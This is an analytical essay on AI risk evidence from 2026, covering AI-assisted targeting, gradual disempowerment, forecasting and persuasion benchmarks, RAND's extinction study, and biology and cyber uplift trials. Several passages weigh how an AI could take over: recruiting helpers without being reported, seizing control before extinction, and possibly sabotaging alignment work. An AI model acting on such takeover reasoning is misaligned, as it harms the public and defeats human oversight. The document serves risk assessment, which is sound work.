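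Critch imagines two countries with automatic systems for detecting an attack. In one version, the machines retaliate by themselves. In the other, officers have orders to retaliate whenever the machine reports an attack. A malfunction starts a catastrophic war in both versions, so putting a person in the loop helps only if that person has the time and authority to question the report. Suppose there is one false alarm a year. If officers have half an hour to think and recognise 999 out of 1,000 false alarms, the risk of an accidental war over 20 years is about 2 per cent. If they have two minutes and recognise only 950 out of 1,000, the risk is about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest loss of judgement can matter when the same decision recurs.

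### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. US forces were choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to combine intelligence and help plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

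Press accounts describe several failures. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems didn't share information properly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for reasons of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Erfan cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

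Others put less blame on the software. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Semafor also explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them by 26 November, so nobody outside it can say with confidence how much the AI contributed.

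If the press accounts are right, this was an organisational failure. Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes, and the checks that could have caught the mistake didn't keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The case supports the claim that people can rely too heavily on a tool without anyone intending the result, but it is not evidence of existential risk. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI, and the US military could still decide to slow down and check.

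### Would owners, voters and courts keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues, first argues that although people would stop earning wages, some would still own the companies, the computers and the land. If AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to these owners. In the growth example, the 9,100 units that AI directs could all belong to human shareholders, who might be very happy with the outcome.

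It is less clear how much control ownership gives. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter notes that shareholders today know little about what their companies do, yet the companies mostly serve them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were owners too, so the example doesn't show that owners as a group would lose out to their own machines.

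The critic also asks how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could lose power if their AI were aligned. Honest AI advisers would warn them, and there would be few enough leaders to negotiate with each other. The critic expects a small group to gain most of the power, and guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite successful alignment. Critch is far more pessimistic. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out at 50 per cent, on top of other risks.

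I find the critique persuasive about the people at the top, but not very reassuring for everyone else. Most people own little capital, so they would rely on votes and courts. Voters can still remove a government that neglects them, as long as elections are fair and the winners control the state. Courts offer weaker protection against gradual change, because they usually need a specific wrong and someone to hold responsible for it.

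The critique's strongest case for total disempowerment relies on AI that is slightly misaligned. Companies sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, and customers come to prefer them. People who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. This could happen without any AI seeking power, but it might not last. Over the years, millions of capable AI systems would be working on alignment. They would probably either fix such flaws or sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the usual takeover scenario.

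*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios bring in social institutions without explaining well enough how those institutions would change.

### Why would the loss be permanent?

People have reversed many bad arrangements, and a slow change gives them longer to notice. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would fail.

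Kulveit and colleagues answer that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. An automated state wouldn't rely on people in this way, and it could use surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

Dependence also makes it harder to change course. A country that uses AI for 5 per cent of its food, power and medical care could switch it off with some inconvenience. At 95 per cent, switching it off would kill people, and few would remember how to do the work. So it is easiest to reverse course early, when there is least reason to. But a country could still do it slowly, by retraining people over 20 years. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented that too, such as a rival that would overtake any country that tried, or rulers who didn't want their citizens to regain power. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*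 argues that the loss could be permanent even if people knew how to build AI that accepts shutdown and had superhuman advisers that weren't scheming against them. Permanence still seems the least certain step in the argument, because it has to hold everywhere and for ever.

Researchers have begun to make the idea more precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically, with an AI that only gives advice gaining influence over the person it advises. A simpler calculation shows how gradual this could be. A manager who each year hands over a tenth of the decisions they still make alone will have about 12 per cent of them left after 20 years, without making any large change. In military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment,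 and suggests tracking it over time to catch it early.

Some early data on individuals come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined chatbot conversations for signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, made value judgements that weren't really their own or acted against their own interests. Severe cases were rare, but several measures rose during the study. Signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs began to rise markedly in June 2025, and signs of moderate vulnerability in users appeared in about 4 per cent of conversations by November. These trends come from conversations that users had rated, which may not be typical, and the people using chatbots may have changed over the period. Even if many citizens lean too heavily on chatbots, their society could still hold elections that remove bad governments.

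## How far AI turns thinking into physical power

Almost every position described so far depends on how fast better thinking becomes power over the physical world. Comparing mathematics, software and medicine gives a rough measure of this speed, because AI did impressive work in all three in 2026 and physical processes slow progress in each to a different degree.

AI can make progress in mathematics with hardly any delay. On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December the blogger djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that, of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most, 32 had been solved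 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The Riemann hypothesis, one of a famous list of prize questions called the Millennium Problems, was also proved with AI in November. That summer, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Problem that year at 5 per cent, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

In software, AI's gains shrink between writing code and getting it to users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The developers proposed twice as many code changes each, and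 the firm later reversed no larger a share of them. This gives some reason to doubt that worse code explains why releases and downloads lagged.

The two percentages also give a crude estimate of how much of the work isn't coding. Suppose writing code became 2.8 times faster, everything else took as long as before, and releases rose by a factor of 1.3. By Amdahl's law, writing code would have been about 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program before the speed-up. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent unless reviewing, testing and deciding what to build also became faster. The estimate treats the highest figure for coding as typical, so it probably overstates the share of work that isn't coding.

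The delay is longest in medicine. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). Testing the drug takes much longer than the day needed to check a proof, because researchers have to see whether it works in patients, not just whether an argument is right, and they can't make the patients' lungs scar faster.

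Not everything physical has to take as long as the drug. People could shorten the safety checks in an emergency, and firms could let AI review and release software as well as write it. Part of the waiting comes from nature, and that is the only part an AI couldn't bargain, buy or cheat its way around.

Automated laboratories can shorten the human steps in an experiment. Suppose a technician takes a day to set up an experiment, the cells take three days to grow, and a scientist takes another day to read the results and plan the next experiment. A robot and an AI that did the human steps instantly would cut the cycle from five days to three. They could also run a thousand cultures at once, though this helps much less when each experiment depends on the results of the last.

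### Can AI see further ahead than people?

An AI that foresaw events much better than anyone else could do a lot with limited physical means. It could predict which company would be worth buying, which official would give way and when nobody would be watching. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast much better than trained humans, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that huge amounts of computation give a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. They think good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, meaning the uncertainty that would remain however well anyone used the available data.

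The most prominent test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its scoring builds on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the benchmark, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. The institute expected the lead to disappear around November 2026.

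The gap between AI and superforecasters probably closed sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

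Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update, though they normally forecast and update in teams. It also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current price, which works as a ready-made probability. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

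Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a pure copier would do. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 50. These were the scores on market questions in August:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
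| Anyone who simply copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models were nearly useless without the price, and did slightly worse than the price alone when they had it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck in so many tests.

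This objection is strong against most of the leaderboard but weaker against the claim of parity. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some wrote that they had used them, so if Cassi's system was only copying prices cleverly, the humans may have been doing something similar. The superforecasters and Cassi's system were the only two entries that came close to beating the price convincingly, and Cassi's margin was slightly larger.

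Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids some of these problems by running new contests and hiding its professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of bots finished 20 points per question behind its team of professionals. Metaculus found that by spring 2026 the gap was only 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to rule out luck. In the latest results, published on 1 December, the gap was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individual professionals still have some advantage, since four of the ten beat every bot.

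So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though it looked much safer a year and a half ago. If they are right about the irreducible error, the bots' rapid progress should now stall near the human level. Their wording may also make the prediction too hard to disprove. They count mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If a professional who consults the best bot is still a "trained human", no bot could beat the professionals by much. A fair contest would let the humans use spreadsheets and search engines but not the bots.

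A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which are harder than the forecasts these contests measure. It has to predict what would happen *if* it did something, such as whether anyone would notice if it rented a thousand servers. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still rate them below the best superforecasters. So they are weaker at the skill that matters most for a takeover. Companies have good reason to improve it, because good policy advice depends on the same skill.

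AI's clearest advantage in forecasting is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. An organisation with thousands of forecasts as good as a superforecaster's would have something no government has had, even if none of them was better than a person's.

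### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which an AI without a body might need to do.

The earlier evidence was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the existing studies and found an average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But the results varied a great deal with the setting. In one experiment with 900 participants, summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 had personal information about the people it was talking to, and its odds of persuading them were 81 per cent higher than those of a human without that information. If the odds were otherwise even, the AI would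 succeed about 64 per cent of the time.

Most of these studies used members of the public as the human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much more skilled persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

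| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

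The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies, not from special insight into human weakness. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the debaters fell to zero. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

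These three experiments don't test the prediction about self-interest, because changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth comes a little closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But donating part of a £1 bonus hardly goes against your own interests, and nobody in the study had to risk their job or break the law.

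The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a lasting effect on new donations. An AI that needed loyal helpers for years would have to keep talking to them, though unlike a human recruiter it could easily do so.

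An AI also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If it approached a million people with a dangerous request and 1 in 10,000 agreed, it would gain 100 helpers. But if 1 in 1,000 of the others reported the conversation, the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports. Recruiting on a large scale therefore works much better for requests that sound innocent, such as renting a warehouse, than for ones that reveal the plan. A more persuasive AI would gain more helpers from each attempt, but people who refused could still report it.

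### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

An AI could be persuasive and well informed and still lack any physical means of killing everyone. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out whether such means exist. Their report is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and the lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

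The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to be wiped out. It then tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

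The team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The obvious obstacle is how close to total the killing would have to be. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave

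8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe that left only 5,000 survivors would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of humanity.

This arithmetic alone is a bit too comforting. If the survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have 100 of them, without electricity, medicine or anyone who knew how to run the waterworks, and many would die later. The better argument is that survivors wouldn't be spread evenly, because remote communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. An attacker would have to find and reach them all, which RAND thought would be very difficult but couldn't rule out.

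Climate change was the least reassuring case. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries, and the RAND team found that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

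In all three cases, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep going once there are no people left to maintain it

The persuasion experiments bear on the third item, though only for requests that required very little of people. The last item looks furthest away. The report describes an AI that uses drones to spread a disease, and says the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Somebody has to repair the power lines, deliver the fuel and replace the broken servers, and RAND thinks an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do this. Repairing a substation after a storm is much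 harder for a robot than handling test tubes in a tidy laboratory.

An AI could perhaps do without this if it finished before the power failed. The isolated communities therefore matter a lot to RAND's argument, because they force the attacker to keep working after the collapse, when the machines are least reliable.

### Could extinction happen by accident?

Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". According to the report, extinction is also implausible unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and even then the actor would face serious obstacles. If this is right, intent matters much more for extinction than for lesser catastrophes. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, and thousands of firms could make the same disastrous mistake, but neither would involve a deliberate effort to find and kill the survivors.

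The intent could come from a human instead of the AI. RAND refers to an actor, and Hosu and Nielsen suggest that a human who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective. But in the pathogen scenario, somebody or something still has to kill the people in isolated communities after most others, probably including that human, have died. A tool that waits for instructions would stop at that point. A human could therefore provide the goal for a catastrophe with a non-agentic AI, but would probably need an agent to turn it into extinction. The climate scenario is an exception, because the gases would keep warming the planet with nobody in charge.

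RAND's claim about accidents also assumes that people can still intervene. The report says that nobody could release gases on the necessary scale unintentionally, because they would have to hide the release from human observers. They would need to hide it only if the observers could stop it. In Critch's story about automated companies, nobody wants extinction, but the companies use up the oxygen and people can no longer stop them. In a similar world, companies might fill the air with industrial gases because the gases were useful and the systems in control didn't need to breathe.

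### Taking control first

Critics of the study make a broader version of this objection. Someone who wants to rule a country needs only to show enough force to make further resistance seem pointless, so they don't usually begin by killing its inhabitants. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The critics argue that an AI could gain control in a similar way and then take as long as it liked, perhaps centuries, to decide what to do with us. Methods that were too slow or too obvious before would then work.

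An AI that already ruled would have only two of RAND's four requirements left to meet, the objective and the ability to survive without humans. It would already control the power plants and factories, and it wouldn't need to deceive anyone. It would also have time to become independent of humans, and could order people to build the robots that would eventually replace them. Extinction could also follow without the objective, if the AI took the land and energy for some other purpose.

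The objection is right about how conquest works, and RAND's question does leave out the route that Carlsmith and Christiano worry about most. But Rotterdam's defenders faced an army that was already in the country. An AI would first have to obtain something equivalent, and the difficulties with suppliers, servers and suspicious neighbours apply to that step. RAND's study provides very little evidence on whether an AI could take control, and its critics don't show that one could.

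RAND's hypothesis is also odd because it requires a threat to be *conclusive*, so a scenario with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would not refute it. Vermeer says that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill us all, and that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, which would help whether or not he is right about AI.

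### Results that should change minds

Some tests that could help resolve this dispute are under way. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 to replace the human forecasts from 2024, and is also developing a benchmark for conditional questions. If bots clearly beat professional forecasters over several seasons, including on questions about what would happen if someone acted differently, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's few testable predictions would be wrong. If bots stayed level with humans for years while the underlying models kept improving, that would be good evidence that the unpredictability of events limits forecasting, and people who expect a superintelligence to outplan everyone should lower their estimates.

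A useful experiment on persuasion would test whether AI can get people to give up something they want to keep, and whether they still give it up after a night's sleep or a talk with a friend. A bigger study of political opinions would add little. The experiment would be hard to run ethically, but researchers could use moderate sums of money, or ask employees to break a rule that they believe is real but that is harmless to break. A large AI advantage in this experiment would be much more worrying than the £1 donations.

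The software figures are worth following because they will respond quickly. If releases and downloads begin to catch up with the amount of code, organisations are removing their own bottlenecks, and the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect will look temporary. If the amount of code doubles again and releases barely increase, their case gets stronger. We could infer little about drugs or factories from either result.

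The most informative result would be a data centre and its power supply running for a year without a person touching anything. Until machines can do that, an AI that got rid of humanity would soon shut down, so any system that understood its position would have a strong reason to keep people alive. This dependence protects us from extinction much better than it protects us from being ruled, since a ruler can control the people it depends on, as governments do with their electricians.

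## How much AI has helped people who intend harm

Someone who misuses AI needs help only with what they couldn't manage alone, not robots that can keep a power grid running. Researchers can measure this help in controlled trials. They call it "uplift", meaning how much better people do with an AI than with other public sources. In biology, the trials use harmless substitutes for an attack. Computer security has plenty of real attacks to study, but it is harder to tell how much AI contributed to each.

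### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks, both groups worked without teachers on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models lacked the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

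Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

There were some signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Specialists and superforecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would complete the central tasks.

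The same generation of models looked far more useful in a trial run entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted without AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The AI often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of it.

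### Why test scores don't carry over to the bench

An expert who writes a test question has already worked out what to ask. At the bench, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the AI, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand. Every step also has to work. Suppose an experiment has five steps that need knowledge and five that need manual skill, and a novice has an even chance at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each knowledge step to 95 per cent, the total becomes

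0.95^5 × 0.5^5 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

In that case, AI has made success about 25 times as likely, but nearly everyone still fails. Under the access model, that increase could be serious if enough people tried.

Poor manual skill doesn't fully explain the disappointing laboratory result, however. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. The task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right materials were among those they requested. But many of these people then used the wrong materials, and the AI had often given bad advice.

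| People in the AI group who | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical stage, 12 (41 per cent) did. If good advice had brought all 60 to that stage and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. They might have done worse, since the people who avoided the AI's mistakes may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current AI could help a novice.

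Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial gives this some support. More than half of the novices *without* AI succeeded in growing cells, a task the researchers had expected untrained people to find difficult.

### Planners, experts and machines

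In other trials, people write a plan and specialists judge whether it would work. An early RAND trial found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI, but it used models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study by Amazon researchers and their collaborators. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the specialists who graded the plans didn't know which participants had used AI. The study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. It set the minimum size of an attack at 100 casualties, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence that AI could help someone cause a catastrophe.

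Most of these trials recruit novices, although people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. It also suggests that specialists would gain speed and breadth more than new competence. These are judgements rather than trial results, but they matter because Aum Shinrikyo's recruits included trained scientists.

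Machines could also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks, one of which involved getting past the screening of DNA orders. In a laboratory check, a model also wrote a program that a robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Stephen Turner points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people still prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. He adds that the work doesn't establish that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

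AI companies have tightened their rules without waiting for conclusive trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter category than it had used before. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, which requires extra safeguards. Both companies acted as a precaution, and neither said it had shown that a novice could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI still tests for this danger, and its GPT-6.2 system card includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

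The main safeguards are training models to refuse, filters that check conversations for dangerous biology, and tighter security around the models. It is hard to know how well they work. In the computer-based trial, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. But only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, so this is weak evidence of how well the stricter rules work.

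### Faster and cheaper computer attacks

AI is already helping attackers in computer security. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. The frameworks began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models, buying access to the latter from illegal resellers. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later work, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

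Artex is the framework attracting the most attention. Martin writes that it was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. "A marked rise" gives no figure for the increase. Even an exact count of incidents wouldn't measure the damage, because one flaw in widely used software can lead to many break-ins at once.

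The NCSC found nothing novel in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, or in the hacking tools their agents used. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But speed and low cost can matter more than novelty. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 firms have not fixed a well-known vulnerability. A person who checks five firms a day would need about five and a half years to find all 100, while a system that can check every firm overnight would find them in one night.

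The finding may also be going out of date. On 1 December, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the exercise contained no planted flaw. The models therefore had to find a way in that the designers hadn't prepared. Although the exercise wasn't an attack on a real company, it tested the ability to find new flaws, which is more worrying than the ability to find known ones quickly.

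The frameworks have some agency, since they choose their next steps, learn from failures and keep trying. The autumn attacks are therefore poor evidence about what AI could do for criminals if it only answered questions. They are better evidence that people can supply the harmful goal, since criminals and state-sponsored groups decided to use the tools. None of these reports describes an AI that went looking for victims on its own. In many cases a person could have carried out the same attack by hand, but more slowly. Much of the advantage came from not needing a person at every step, so removing the agency would have prevented some of the harm.

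### The cryptography findings

Some knowledge is dangerous regardless of the goals of the system that found it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people had thought. Researchers at each company had discovered this independently in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they have always existed. Anyone who had the results could exploit the weaknesses even if both companies deleted the models.

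The companies also said that the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers and which rely on different mathematics. The companies haven't named any algorithms, and they have restricted access to the results and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell which systems are at risk. The companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

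Official US warnings seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes a notice in which the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is mainly to information that must stay secret for years. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once a method becomes available, and no later software update will protect those copies.

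The findings raise the question of whether companies should slow or pause such research. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her to defend its position.

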